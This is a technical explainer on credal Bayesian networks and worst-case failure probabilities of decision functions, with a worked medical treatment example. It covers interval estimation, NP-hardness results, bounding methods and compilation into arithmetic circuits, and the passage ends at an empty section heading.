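The imprecise Dirichlet model, which Walley introduced, starts from Bayesian statistics. A Dirichlet prior is a distribution over a row's possible probabilities, and it works like s imaginary observations made before the study. If a share t of these are patients with symptoms, the estimate after seeing n cases among N patients is

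(n + s × t) / (N + s)

There may be no good grounds for choosing t. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the general remedy, which is to replace the single prior with a set of priors and update each one. Here the set contains a prior for every t from 0 to 1. Hutter shows in *Practical Robust Estimators for the Imprecise Dirichlet Model* (2009) that this leads to the interval from n/(N + s) to (n + s)/(N + s). Walley recommends an s between 1 and 2. With s = 2, the interval for the study is 12/42 to 14/42, or about 0.286 to 0.333.

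This method removes the need to choose t but not the need to choose s. Troffaes, Walter and Kelly (2013), in *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models*, apply it to systems with backup components that a single cause can disable together. In their example, a system with four components has 36 recorded failures, of which 35 disabled one component and one disabled two. The estimated probability that a failure disables all four is 0.001 under one published prior and 0.025 under a uniform prior, a difference they find "somewhat alarming". They let the analyst give a range for each prior expectation, and they consider values of s between 1 and 10 reasonable.

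The choice of s matters most for events that have not happened yet, because a small s can make a rare disaster look very unlikely after a fairly short record. With s = 2, the 36 failures reduce the initial upper estimate for a four-component failure by a factor of 19, compared with only 4.6 for s = 10.

For a worst-case guarantee, the more serious problem is that the interval often misses the true probability. It contains the estimates that different priors would give. If the true probability is 0.3, the interval from a study of 40 patients contains it only when the study finds 11 or 12 cases, which happens about 27% of the time. Bayesian credible intervals do aim to contain the true value, but Hutter treats combining the two kinds of interval as a separate problem. A modeller who used the plain interval as a credal set would probably exclude the true row.

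A confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality does control how often this happens. For N independent patients with the same probability of symptoms, the inequality limits the chance that the observed share is off by ε or more:

P(error ≥ ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2Nε²)

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for ε gives √(ln 40 / (2N)). For 40 patients this is about 0.21, so the interval is 0.30 ± 0.21. It is nearly nine times as wide as the imprecise Dirichlet interval, but intervals computed this way contain the true probability in at least 95% of such studies.

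Hoeffding's inequality is cautious because it holds for every true probability. The exact binomial (Clopper–Pearson) interval for 12 cases in 40 runs from about 0.17 to 0.47 and also has at least 95% coverage. Hoeffding's formula is convenient for planning because the width of its interval depends only on the number of patients. A margin of ±0.1 needs 185 patients, and a margin of ±0.2 needs 47.

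These numbers apply to each row separately. If a tenth of patients have s3, the severe strain, a study that enrols patients at random has to examine about 1,850 people to find 185 with it. Wijk and colleagues point out that a credal network can use wider sets for rows with little data. In their example, the widest interval is for the symptoms of s3, which they limit to a tenth of patients.

### From intervals to confidence in the bound

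The final bound holds if every true row lies in its set. Suppose the three symptom intervals in the treatment example are 95% confidence intervals, so each misses its true value with a probability of at most 5%. By the union bound, the probability that at least one misses is at most the sum of these three probabilities, or 15%. The modeller can therefore have only 85% confidence in a bound that uses all three intervals.

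To get 95% confidence overall, the modeller can allow each interval an error probability of 0.05/3. The sample sizes given by Hoeffding's inequality then rise from 185 to 240 for each mild strain and from 47 to 60 for s3. The increase stays modest even in a large network. With 1,000 uncertain rows for two-valued variables, a margin of ±0.1 needs 530 samples per row. It is harder to find that many samples for every combination of parent values, because some combinations may hardly ever occur.

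The 95% describes how reliable the procedure is over repeated studies. It doesn't mean that the failure probability exceeds the bound in 5% of hospitals, or that the rule fails for 5% of patients. The 95% covers only the rows that come from data. The exact test results and the limit on s3 are assumptions, and a larger sample doesn't make them more reliable.

A confidence interval also does not allow for distribution shift, because it describes the population that the study sampled. Wijk and colleagues assume that the symptoms of each strain stay much the same across settings, so their intervals for symptoms need to cover only estimation error. If the probability of symptoms could also move by 0.05 in a new population, the modeller would have to widen the interval from ±0.1 to ±0.15. More patients from the original population would reduce the 0.1 for estimation error but not the 0.05 for shift.

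### When rows change together

The product form lets every row take its worst value at the same time, but real changes may link the rows. If doctors start to record milder complaints as symptoms, the probability of symptoms will probably rise for all three strains at once. The product form also allows environments where it rises for one strain and falls for another.

The effect can be large. In the original network, the probability that the rule treats someone with a mild strain was 0.207. With the prevalences fixed at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, this probability can rise to 0.288 if the symptom frequencies for s1 and s2 vary independently within their intervals. It reaches that value when symptoms are most frequent for s1 and least frequent for s2. If both frequencies must move by the same amount in the same direction, the highest value is only 0.216. The product form is safe here because its family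 includes the linked changes, but it makes the possible increase nine times as large.

da Rocha and Cozman distinguish sets that the modeller specifies separately for each row from "extensive" sets, which describe all the rows of a variable together. In one of their examples, a two-valued parent and its two-valued child have eight combinations of vertices with separate sets, but an extensive description can reduce these to two. They nevertheless favour separate sets, because free combinations add no constraint that the modeller didn't intend, and they report that every credal network in the literature used them. The price is that a separate set can't express a comparison between rows. For example, the intervals for s1 and s2 guarantee only that the probability of symptoms is at least 0.4 higher with s2. If doctors know that the difference is at least 0.5, that statement links two rows, so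 the product form has to drop it.

Links between rows of different variables can make the guarantee fail. Suppose two hospitals treat equal numbers of patients with s3. In the first, 90% of these patients test positive and 40% have symptoms. In the second, the figures are 10% and 80%. The averages, 50% and 60%, match the example's rows. But the test result and the symptoms disagree for 58% of patients with s3 in the first hospital and 74% in the second, or 66% overall. If a tenth of all patients have s3, the probability of a missed treatment is 0.066, while a network with the average rows gives 0.05.

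Neither hospital fits the example's sets, because neither hospital's test detects s3 with probability exactly 0.5. Someone who looked only at pooled averages wouldn't notice this mismatch. The modeller has to choose sets that cover each hospital or add a hospital variable to the network.

### A weaker form of independence

The missing arrow between the test and the symptoms means that they are independent given the strain. With sets of distributions, independence can be defined in more than one way. Strong independence requires ordinary independence at every vertex of the joint set. Da Rocha and Cozman consider strong independence reasonable when the modeller believes that one correct model exists and wants to know how sensitive the result is to its parameters.

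Epistemic irrelevance is a weaker condition. One variable is epistemically irrelevant to another if learning its value leaves the other's credal set unchanged. The second variable's distribution may still change within that set.

De Bock illustrates this with the two coins whose probabilities of heads lie between 1/4 and 3/4. Suppose heads–heads and tails–tails have probability 1/8 each, and the two mixed outcomes have probability 3/8 each. The first coin then lands heads with probability 1/4 if the second shows heads and 3/4 if it shows tails. Both probabilities lie within the original interval, and the same is true with the coins reversed. Epistemic irrelevance therefore allows this distribution, although the coins depend on each other.

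The probability that the coins show different faces can reach 0.625 under strong independence and 0.75 under epistemic irrelevance, the more permissive assumption. Cozman also studies the largest joint set compatible with the local sets. For the coins, this set puts no limit on their dependence, so the probability can reach 1.

Epistemic irrelevance is also directional. In a network with arrows from smoking to lung cancer and from lung cancer to a test result, smoking is irrelevant to the test result once we know whether the patient has cancer, but this doesn't imply that the test result is irrelevant to smoking. De Bock finds this asymmetry natural and argues that irrelevance, which is a weaker assumption than independence, is more realistic where modellers adopt independence mainly for mathematical convenience.

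In the treatment network, the choice between epistemic irrelevance and strong independence makes no difference, because the test's rows are exact. Under epistemic irrelevance, learning a patient's symptoms must leave the distribution of the test result within its credal set. For each strain, that set has only one member, so the test and the symptoms are independent given the strain. If the test's rows were intervals too, epistemic irrelevance would allow more environments than strong independence. An upper bound that holds for all of those environments would still be valid under strong independence, but it might be looser than necessary.

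### Sets or distributions over the parameters

A modeller can give each uncertain parameter a probability distribution instead of a set. The probability of failure then becomes a random quantity with a mean and a variance. *Variance Computation for Weighted Model Counting with Knowledge Compilation Approach* (Nakamura, Nishino and Yasuda, 2026) shows how to compute the variance. Weighted model counting adds up the weights of all the ways to make a logical formula true, and a standard encoding turns a probability in a Bayesian network into such a sum.

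One approach measures how much a probability varies, and the other finds its worst case. Consider again the probability of treating someone with a mild strain, with the prevalences fixed. If the symptom frequencies for s1 and s2 vary independently and uniformly over their intervals, this probability has a mean of 0.207 and a standard deviation of about 0.033, so the worst case of 0.288 is about 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the two frequencies always move in opposite directions, the standard deviation rises to about 0.047, but the worst case stays at 0.288. Nakamura and colleagues assume that different parameters are independent, which is a common assumption when parameters come from data, but a worst case over credal sets doesn't depend on it.

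A variance alone is also a weak basis for a guarantee. Cantelli's inequality limits how often a random quantity exceeds its mean by a given number of standard deviations, whatever the shape of its distribution. With a standard deviation of 0.033, it gives a limit of about 0.35 on the probability of unneeded treatment, with 95% certainty. This limit is both higher and less certain than the worst case. A modeller who trusts the full distributions could calculate a much tighter limit, but would have to justify their shape as well as their range.

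In return, the variance is easier to compute. The method of Nakamura and colleagues takes polynomial time for networks of constant treewidth, whose structure stays close to a tree as they grow. Credal inference is NP-hard even for these networks. Nakamura and colleagues tested their method on 70 published networks with 3 to 122 two-valued variables. Once the circuit was built, computing a variance took at most 0.025 seconds.

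The variance can also help a modeller decide which data to collect. In a network about algae, Nakamura and colleagues estimated the probability of one chlorophyll level at 0.528, with a standard deviation of 0.062. They then reduced the variance of each of the 43 parameters to a tenth of its original value, one at a time. The most effective reduction lowered the variance of the result by 26%, and it was to a parameter outside chlorophyll's own probability table. A modeller with credal sets could use the same analysis to choose which rows to study further, then use the new data to narrow the sets for those rows.

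## What is the maximum failure probability, and why is it hard to compute?

A credal Bayesian network describes a family of environments, and a guarantee has to hold in the worst of them. Wijk and colleagues define the maximum marginal probability, MARmax, as the largest probability of an event e that any environment in the family can produce:

MARmax(e) = the largest P(e) over all Θ in C

Here C is the product of the rows' credal sets, and Θ consists of one distribution from each set. The event e fixes the values of some variables, and "marginal" means that the probability of e is a sum over the values of all the others. When e is a failure event, MARmax is the maximum failure probability. A hospital that can accept missed treatments in up to 6% of patients needs to know whether MARmax is at most 0.06.

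### Why it is enough to check the vertices

To compute P(e) in one environment, take every complete setting of the variables that agrees with e, multiply the probabilities that the network assigns to it, and add up the products. Each product contains exactly one number from each variable's conditional probability table, because the parents' values select a single row. Two numbers from the same row therefore never appear in the same product. If the other rows stay fixed, P(e) depends on a row (θ1, …, θm) as follows:

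P(e) = a + b1θ1 + … + bmθm

The other rows determine a and the b's. This linearity explains the earlier claim that some worst environment has a vertex in every row. Starting from any worst environment, an analyst can move one row at a time to the vertex that gives the highest P(e) with the other rows fixed, without ever lowering P(e). So if every credal set has finitely many vertices, a finite search can find the maximum.

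That search can be very long. In an example from da Rocha and Cozman, four variables have three values each, and three of them are parents of the fourth. Each parent has one credal set and the child has 27, one for each combination of its parents' values, which makes 30. If each set has three vertices, there are 3^30 combinations, or about 206 trillion. A computer that checked a million per second would need six and a half years. For changes to six variables of the insurance network, Wang and colleagues count about 10^36 interventions.

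Linear programming copes with very large problems, but P(e) is linear only in one row at a time. It multiplies numbers from different rows, so it can have several peaks. Suppose that the test in the treatment example were less well understood and detected the severe strain s3 with a probability r between 0.3 and 0.8. Symptoms appear under s3 with a probability v between 0.4 and 0.8. The rule misses a patient with s3 when the test and the symptoms disagree, which has probability r(1 − v) + (1 − r)v:

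| | v = 0.4 | v = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| r = 0.3 | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| r = 0.8 | 0.56 | 0.32 |

Misses are most likely at r = 0.3 and v = 0.8. But at r = 0.8 and v = 0.4, changing either probability alone makes misses less likely, so a search that changes one row at a time can stop there without finding the worst combination.

### The exact answers for the treatment example

In the original example, the test detects s3 with probability exactly 0.5, and the maximum is easy to find by hand. With p1, p2 and p3 as the prevalences again, write v1, v2 and v3 for the probabilities of symptoms. The probability of a missed treatment is

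p3 × (0.5 × (1 − v3) + 0.5 × v3) = 0.5 × p3

The symptom rate cancels out because a test that is positive for half of the patients with s3 disagrees with their symptoms half the time, however common the symptoms are. Since p3 is at most 0.1, the maximum failure probability is 0.05. Half of the 32 vertex combinations reach this maximum. The circuit method of Wijk and colleagues gives an upper bound of 0.07.

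Errors of both kinds together take slightly more work. The rule treats a patient with s1 with probability 0.05 + 0.9 × v1 and a patient with s2 with probability 0.95 − 0.9 × v2. Both are mistakes, so the total probability of error is

p1 × (0.05 + 0.9 × v1) + p2 × (0.95 − 0.9 × v2) + 0.5 × p3

With v1 between 0.1 and 0.3 and v2 between 0.7 and 0.9, the error probability for either mild strain is at most 0.32. The error probability for s3 is 0.5, so the worst environment has as much of s3 as the credal set allows, which is 0.1. The maximum is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.32 = 0.338.

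An analyst could also bound the two kinds of error separately and add the results. Missed treatments peak at 0.05 when s3 is at its limit, and unneeded treatments peak at 0.32 when nobody has s3. The sum, 0.37, is a valid upper bound on the total error, but no environment attains it because s3 can't be both at its limit and absent.

To get 0.338 from a method that computes MARmax, the analyst has to express misclassification as a single event that fixes the values of variables. Misclassification here is a union of three joint outcomes (s3 without treatment, s1 with treatment and s2 with treatment), and no single assignment of values to S and T covers all three. The analyst therefore adds an error node whose parents are S and T. Its six rows give probability 1 to "error" for these three outcomes and to "no error" for the other three. The failure event is then that this node has the value "error".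 The node's probabilities are exact, so the number of vertex combinations stays at 32.

### Conditional rates

The maximum of 0.05 is a share of all patients, whereas the share of severely ill patients who go untreated is 0.5 in every environment where s3 occurs. A conditional rate like this is a ratio of two probabilities, so it is a different query from MARmax. Here, though, an ordinary MARmax computation can give the answer by setting the prevalence of s3 to 1 and maximising the probability of no treatment. This works because S has no parents, so learning that a patient has s3 has the same effect on the network's predictions as giving everyone s3.

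There is no such shortcut for the share of treated patients who didn't need treatment. If s3 is absent from a population, every treatment is unneeded, so this share can reach 100%. But in any population, at most 32% of all patients receive unneeded treatment.

A conditional rate stays at or below μ in every environment if

P(failure and condition) − μ × P(condition) ≤ 0

holds throughout the family, provided that the condition always has positive probability. The subtraction is what makes this harder than MARmax. Raising one entry of a row can increase both terms, so it may push the difference either way. da Rocha and Cozman consider two parents with a shared child, each with three values, and five vertices for every credal set. There are 48,828,125 vertex combinations. They prove that for the probability of a parent's value given the child's, only the smallest and largest probabilities of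 the child's observed value matter in each of its nine rows, which reduces the number to 12,800. For the joint probability of the same two values, only the largest ones matter. That leaves the 25 combinations of the parents' vertices.

### How hard is the problem in general?

A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial-time method for it would also give polynomial-time methods for a large class of problems for which no such method is known. How hard MARmax is depends on the graph, the number of values each variable can take, and the kind of query. A polytree is a graph with at most one undirected path between any two nodes, and a tree is a polytree in which each node has at most one parent.

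| Graph | Values per variable | Query | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree | Any number | Joint event | Polynomial |
| Tree | At most three | Conditional probability | NP-hard |
| Polytree | Two | One variable, with or without evidence | Polynomial |
| Polytree | At most three | One variable, no evidence | NP-hard |
| Any | Two | One variable, no evidence | NP^PP-hard |

*On the Complexity of Strong and Epistemic Credal Networks* (Mauá, de Campos and colleagues, 2013) proves the three hardness results. The class NP^PP in the last row is believed to be much harder than NP. We can quickly check a guessed solution to an NP problem, but checking a guess at the worst environment in a general network requires computing the failure probability in that environment, which amounts to a counting problem.

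The proof of the last result starts from the problem of deciding whether some setting of the first k true/false variables in a logical formula makes the formula true for most settings of the rest. Mauá and colleagues turn each of the first k variables into a node with a completely free row and each remaining variable into a fair coin. Every AND, OR and NOT becomes a node that computes its result exactly. The maximum probability that the final node is true exceeds one half only if such a setting exists. For example, with the formula "A and (B or C)" and k = 1, the worst environment always sets A to true, and the maximum is 0.75. All rows in this network are either exact or completely free, so the problem is already this hard for the credal sets that Wang and colleagues use.

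For polytrees, Mauá and colleagues use the partition problem, which asks whether a list of whole numbers splits into two groups with equal sums. They scale the numbers so that they add up to 2. A chain of three-valued variables starts with probability 1/3 on each value. For each number w in the list, a two-valued node with a free row chooses whether to multiply the probability of the first value or the second by 2 to the power −w. The lost probability moves to the third value for good. If the numbers in the first group sum to s, the third value ends with probability

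1 − (2^(−s) + 2^(s−2)) / 3

This reaches its maximum of 2/3 only at s = 1, where the two groups are equal. The list 3, 2, 1 splits evenly and gives 2/3, or about 0.667, but 3, 1, 1 cannot be split evenly and gives about 0.663. A method that finds the exact maximum has to tell such cases apart. The hardness result is about finding that exact maximum, and an approximate answer could be good enough for a hospital.

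An earlier proof by da Rocha and Cozman needed variables whose number of values grew with the problem. The newer proof needs only three values per variable. When variables have two values, the 2U algorithm of Fagiuoli and Zaffalon is exact and takes polynomial time. It is fast because it needs only one interval for each credal set, however many combinations of vertices went into it.

The hardness result for trees applies only to conditional probabilities. For a joint event on a tree, an algorithm can work upwards from the leaves and choose the best vertex for each row. Each row affects only one branch, so its best vertex doesn't depend on choices elsewhere.

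Adding a decision function usually destroys these convenient structures. The treatment environment is a tree, but the decision node T has both R and V as parents, which closes a loop. The same happens whenever two inputs of a decision function share a cause, as the inputs of a useful predictor often do. The general result is therefore the relevant one in most applications. However, it concerns the hardest cases, and a particular network may be easy, as the treatment example is.

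### The link to MAP inference

Wang and colleagues relate the problem to MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference, which finds the values of chosen variables that are most probable together with the evidence. They show how to convert each problem into the other when each row is either exact or free.

Adding two nodes for each chosen variable turns a MAP problem into a worst-case problem. The first node has a free row and represents a guess of the variable's value. The second is true exactly when the guess is right. The answer to the MAP problem is the maximum probability that all the guesses are right and the evidence holds. The new network is only linearly larger, and its treewidth (a measure of how far it is from a tree) rises by at most 2.

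In the other direction, each free row becomes a node whose value is the outcome that the row produces. Further nodes pass on the outcome from the row that matches the parents' actual values. The setting of the row nodes that is most probable jointly with the failure event describes a worst environment. This conversion at most doubles the treewidth, and the tables grow polynomially.

Other credal sets allow a similar conversion, which da Rocha and Cozman attribute to Cano, Cano and Moral. For each set, it adds a node with one value per vertex. In the treatment example, these nodes have 4, 2, 2 and 2 values, which gives 32 possible settings. If all values of each node are equally likely, the highest joint probability of an error and a setting is 0.338/32, and multiplying by 32 recovers the maximum failure probability of 0.338. Better MAP solvers can therefore improve worst-case analysis too.

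Mauá and colleagues refer to a 2012 proof that a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme exists for credal networks whose treewidth and number of values per variable stay below fixed limits. Such a scheme gets within any chosen factor of the optimum, in time polynomial in the network's size and the required precision. Because the factor is known, the approximation would also give a guaranteed upper bound. But the computation these methods need tends to rise steeply with treewidth, and including a decision function can make the treewidth large. When Wang and colleagues encoded three benchmark networks together with classifiers, the treewidths ranged from 24 to 58.

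### Exact methods

Credal variable elimination removes the network's variables one at a time, as standard methods for Bayesian networks do. At each step it passes on a set of tables, one for each combination of vertices considered so far. da Rocha and Cozman's version removes any table that is a weighted average of others, because it can't be needed for the maximum. Their algorithm examined 2,393 of more than a million combinations in one network, and 3,490 of more than a billion in a model of why a car fails to start. Plain enumeration could not finish either computation.

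This kind of pruning works best when the tables are small. In an earlier attempt, da Rocha and Cozman found that it rarely removed anything once the tables had about six or more dimensions. Densely connected networks produce large tables, so exact elimination can run out of memory. On the benchmark that Wijk and colleagues used, it exceeded 16 gigabytes on a fifth of the queries.

Another approach treats the search as an optimisation problem. Multilinear programming works directly with P(e) as a polynomial in the rows' probabilities. Integer programming uses the fact that a maximum lies at a combination of vertices, and represents the choice of each vertex by a variable b that is 0 or 1. The products that make the problem non-linear can then be removed. If x lies between 0 and 1, the product z = b × x satisfies

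z ≥ 0,  z ≤ b,  z ≤ x,  z ≥ x + b − 1

and no other z satisfies all four inequalities. What remains is a linear problem with some whole-number variables, for which good general solvers exist. Wijk and colleagues cite work by de Campos and Cozman (2007) on integer programming for credal networks, but judge that exact methods perform well only on smaller networks with simple credal sets and in special cases such as polytrees.

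da Rocha and Cozman expected branch-and-bound to be the most promising method for complex networks. It fixes the rows one by one and computes an upper bound on what the remaining rows can still achieve. If that bound is no higher than the best environment found so far, the search skips all the combinations that remain on that branch. A search like this is useful even if it has to stop early, because the highest bound among the unexplored branches, or the best environment found if that is higher, is still a valid upper bound on MARmax. How well it works depends on having good upper bounds that are cheap to compute.

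### Estimates from below

The failure probability in any environment in the family is a lower bound on MARmax, which is the maximum over the whole family. The simplest way to find a good lower bound is local search. Wang and colleagues describe theirs as a game in which each changeable row is a player and all players share the goal of maximising the failure probability. Their search changes one row at a time, choosing the distribution that gives the highest failure probability while the other rows stay fixed. It stops when no change to a single row can increase the failure probability, which guarantees only a local maximum.

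ApproxLP, by Antonucci and colleagues (2015), solves a series of linear programs and also returns a lower bound. Wijk and colleagues describe it as the state of the art among approximate methods in both speed and accuracy. Researchers have also tried simulated annealing, genetic algorithms and gradient search.

None of these methods can certify that a decision function is safe. In the example with the uncertain test, a search that starts from a symptom rate of 0.4 and adjusts the test first will raise r to 0.8 and then stop. With s3 at a prevalence of 0.1, it gives a probability of missed treatment of 0.056. A hospital with a limit of 0.06 might conclude that the limit is met, but the true maximum is 0.062. In such a small problem, restarting the search from other points would probably find this maximum. In a large network, many searches can return the same value and still miss a worse environment.

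A lower bound above the limit proves that the decision function does not meet the limit. If a search finds an environment in the family where the failure probability is that high, the analyst can inspect that environment to see why. The maximum lies between the lower and upper bounds, so if they are close, an exact solver could improve the upper bound only slightly.

### Bounds from above

An upper bound must hold for every environment in the family, including those that no search has checked. The usual way to get one is to enlarge the family until the maximum becomes easy to compute. But the enlarged family may contain environments much worse than any in the original.

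*Towards conservative inference in credal networks using belief functions* (Sangalli, Krak and De Campos, 2025) tests one such method on chains, where each variable depends only on the one before. A belief function is defined by masses that add up to 1, like probabilities, but it can assign a mass to a set of values without dividing it among them. If a mass belongs to the set {a1, a2}, the exact worst case puts all of it on whichever value makes failure more likely. If the two failure probabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the exact calculation uses 0.6, while the belief-function formula combines them to get 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

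In one example, someone draws a ball from an urn with four colours in uncertain proportions and then flips a coin whose bias depends on the colour. The largest possible probability of tails is 0.672. A fast version of the method gives an upper bound of about 0.747, and a version that chooses the masses by linear programming gives about 0.714.

Exact answers are easy to compute for chains, so Sangalli and colleagues could measure how much precision the method loses. In long chains with random credal sets, its intervals were about 40% wider than the exact ones when variables had two values, and about twice as wide as the exact ones when they had five. They conclude that the intervals are often too wide to be practical, although the method did better with two-valued variables and with the masses chosen by linear programming. They leave open how it performs on more complex graphs.

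The method also requires a careful choice of belief function, because several can match the same probability intervals and some of them give false bounds. In one example, each value of a four-valued variable has probability between 0.2 and 0.3. One belief function fits these intervals exactly but gives an event a minimum probability of 0.54, when the true minimum is 0.52. Its upper bound on the probability that the event fails to occur is therefore 0.46, although that probability can reach 0.48. Sangalli and colleagues prove that one standard choice of masses avoids this problem.

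Epistemic irrelevance is a weaker condition than strong independence, so using it instead also enlarges the family and gives a valid upper bound. For conditional probabilities on trees, this bound takes polynomial time to compute, while computing the exact answer under strong independence is NP-hard. But the bound can be loose. In a tree of four binary variables from Mauá and colleagues, the largest conditional probability of one outcome is 0.43 under strong independence and 0.54 under epistemic irrelevance. On polytrees and general graphs, the problem is also hard under epistemic irrelevance, so a decision function with several related inputs needs a different enlargement.

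## How are the environment and the decision function put into one circuit?

Wang and colleagues compile the augmented network, which includes the decision function as a node, into an arithmetic circuit, a graph of sums and products that computes the network's probabilities. Compilation can be slow and the circuit can be very large, but computing each probability then takes only one pass through it. Wijk and colleagues start from the same kind of circuit and obtain their upper bound by enlarging the family of environments in the circuit.

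### The network polynomial

Darwiche (2013), in *A Differential Approach to Inference in Bayesian Networks*, writes a whole Bayesian network as one polynomial with two kinds of variable. A parameter such as θ(b1|a1) stands for one entry in a row, here the probability of b1 given a1. An indicator such as λ(b1) works as a switch. It is 1 if the value b1 is compatible with the event in question and 0 if it isn't. For a network with an arrow from A to B, where both have two values, the polynomial is

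f = λ(a1)λ(b1)θ(a1)θ(b1|a1) + λ(a1)λ(b2)θ(a1)θ(b2|a1) + λ(a2)λ(b1)θ(a2)θ(b1|a2) + λ(a2)λ(b2)θ(a2)θ(b2|a2)

Each term corresponds to one complete setting of the variables. In Darwiche's example, a1 has probability 0.3, and b1 has probability 0.1 given a1 and 0.8 given a2. Setting λ(b2) to 0 and the other indicators to 1 gives the probability of b1. Only two terms are then nonzero, and they add up to 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59.

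The polynomial's form depends on the graph, not on the numbers in the tables, so the same polynomial can represent every environment in a credal family, with different values for the θs. But it has one term for every complete setting of the variables, which is more than a million terms for a network of 20 two-valued variables.

### Factoring it into a circuit

Taking out common factors makes the polynomial shorter:

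f = λ(a1)θ(a1) × [λ(b1)θ(b1|a1) + λ(b2)θ(b2|a1)] + λ(a2)θ(a2) × [λ(b1)θ(b1|a2) + λ(b2)θ(b2|a2)]

Drawn as a graph, this expression is an arithmetic circuit. Its leaves are indicators and parameters, its inner nodes are sums and products, and the root, at the top, holds the result. We compute a probability by filling in the leaves and working upwards. For b1, the first bracket is 0.1 and the second is 0.8, so the root is 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.59 again. This pass uses each edge once, so the amount of computation is proportional to the number of edges, which is the usual measure of a circuit's size.

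Factoring saves little in such a small network, with 8 multiplications instead of 12. Sharing parts of the circuit saves more. For example, in a chain of 20 two-valued variables, each variable depends only on the one before it. Once the third variable has a value, the rest of the calculation doesn't depend on the first two, so every branch that reaches this value can use the same part of the circuit. The whole chain needs 39 sum nodes with two branches each, while its polynomial has 1,048,576 terms. *Learning Arithmetic Circuits* (2012) adds that circuits can be much more compact still when some dependencies disappear for particular values of other variables.

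### Three properties that make the single pass correct

A circuit can return the right number for every complete setting of its variables and still give wrong answers when it sums over settings. *Tractable Boolean and Arithmetic Circuits* (Darwiche, 2022) uses complete subcircuits to explain which properties prevent this. A complete subcircuit starts at the root and includes one branch of every sum node it reaches and all branches of every product node it reaches. The product of its leaves is one term of the circuit's polynomial.

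**Decomposability** means that the parts feeding into a product never share a variable. A circuit that multiplies the table for A by the table for B given A lacks this property. For the complete setting a1 and b1, it correctly gives 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03. But for b1 alone, it gives (0.3 + 0.7) × (0.1 + 0.8) = 0.9 instead of 0.59. The expanded product includes terms such as 0.3 × 0.8, which combines the probability of a1 with a row that applies only to a2. In a decomposable circuit, no subcircuit can assign two different values to the same variable.

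**Smoothness** means that all branches of a sum node contain the same variables, which ensures that every subcircuit gives every variable a value. The entries of a row add up to 1, but replacing the first bracket in the factored polynomial with 1 would break smoothness. The branch for a1 would no longer depend on the value of B, and the circuit would compute the probability of b1 as 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. Restoring smoothness takes time at most quadratic in the size of the circuit.

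With these two properties, one upward pass gives the correct probability of any event that fixes the values of some variables.

**Determinism** means that at most one branch of each sum node is non-zero for any complete setting. Computing a probability doesn't require determinism, and Darwiche reports that dropping it can make a circuit exponentially smaller. But all three properties together ensure that each complete setting with non-zero probability has exactly one subcircuit. In one of his examples without determinism, a setting with a value of 78 has two subcircuits, with values of 15 and 63. An algorithm that replaces sums with maxima to find the largest value of any setting then wrongly returns 63.

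Determinism also helps with compilation, because a deterministic circuit can always use the network's own parameters as its constants. Without determinism, a compiler may have to search for other constants, and the credal sets wouldn't directly apply to those because they restrict the network's parameters.

### Turning the environment into logical clauses

Wang and colleagues first describe the augmented network with a logical formula, rather than factoring the polynomial by hand. The formula is in conjunctive normal form, which means it is a list of clauses that must all be true, where each clause is an "or" of variables and negated variables. It has a true/false variable for every indicator and every parameter.

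Some clauses ensure that each network variable takes exactly one value. For the strain in the treatment example, one clause requires s1, s2 or s3, and three more each rule out one pair. Other clauses make a parameter true exactly when its variable and that variable's parents take the parameter's values. For example, the variable for θ(positive|s3) is true exactly when the patient has s3 and tests positive. The treatment environment needs 7 indicators and 15 parameters. The formula has 12 satisfying assignments, one for each combination of strain, test result and symptoms. In each assignment, the true indicators and parameters are those in one term of the network polynomial.

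Known shortcuts make this encoding smaller by using one variable for equal parameters in the same table. Wang and colleagues avoid these shortcuts because parameters that start out equal may have to change separately. In the treatment example, symptoms appear with probability 0.2 under s1 and are absent with probability 0.2 under s2. These two probabilities are equal at the centre of their intervals but can differ elsewhere, and a shared variable would keep them equal throughout the family.

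### Turning the classifier into clauses

For the decision function, the simplest encoding lists the output for every setting of the inputs, but 16 two-valued inputs have 65,536 settings. Wang and colleagues instead assume that the classifier is available as a Boolean circuit, made of AND, OR and NOT gates. The treatment rule needs only a few gates:

treat = (positive AND symptoms) OR (negative AND no symptoms)

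The Tseitin transformation turns such a circuit into clauses by giving every gate its own variable. If g stands for the first AND gate, three clauses make g true exactly when both of its inputs are true: "not g, or positive", "not g, or symptoms", and "g, or not positive, or not symptoms". The number of clauses grows with the number of gates rather than the number of input settings. Once the inputs have values, the clauses determine the value of every gate and the output.

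Wang and colleagues list Bayesian network classifiers, binarized neural networks and random forests as classifiers that can be encoded as Boolean circuits. Their experiments use only Bayesian network classifiers, including naive Bayes. They first compile each classifier into a decision diagram, a graph that checks the inputs one after another and ends at the output. They then turn each check of an input X into a small group of gates of the form "(X and one continuation) or (not X and the other)". *A SAT-based approach to rigorous verification of Bayesian networks* (2024) uses a similar conversion into multi-valued decision diagrams, in which an input can have more than two values.

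Binarized neural networks limit weights and inputs to −1 and 1. *On Tractable Representations of Binary Neural Networks* (2020) compiles each neuron into a Boolean circuit and connects the circuits the way the neurons are connected. The combined circuit may not be decomposable or deterministic. Joint compilation doesn't require either property, but the compiler has more work to do without them.

Encoding a classifier can be possible but impractical. *Boosting-based Construction of BDDs for Linear Threshold Functions* (2023) reports that earlier encodings of binarized networks can handle only small networks. Even for a single linear threshold classifier with n two-valued inputs, it reports that an established method has a size bound of order 2^(n/2), or about a million for 40 inputs.

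### Joining and compiling the two

The joint formula consists of the clauses for the environment and the classifier. The two sets share only the indicators of the classifier's inputs. In the treatment example, the joint formula still has 12 satisfying assignments, because the rule allows exactly one decision for each assignment that satisfies the environment's clauses.

A program called C2D compiles the joint formula into a logical circuit that is decomposable and deterministic. It splits a problem into two cases, with a chosen variable true in one and false in the other, so the two branches cannot both hold. When the remaining clauses fall into groups that share no variables, it compiles each group separately and joins the results with an AND.

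Wang and colleagues obtain the arithmetic circuit by replacing every OR with a sum and every AND with a product. They set negated variables and gate variables to 1 so that these no longer affect the result. They prove that the circuit has the same polynomial as the augmented network. The circuit therefore stays correct without recompilation when a modeller changes the environment's parameters, but a new decision function requires a new circuit.

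### What a classifier with many inputs costs

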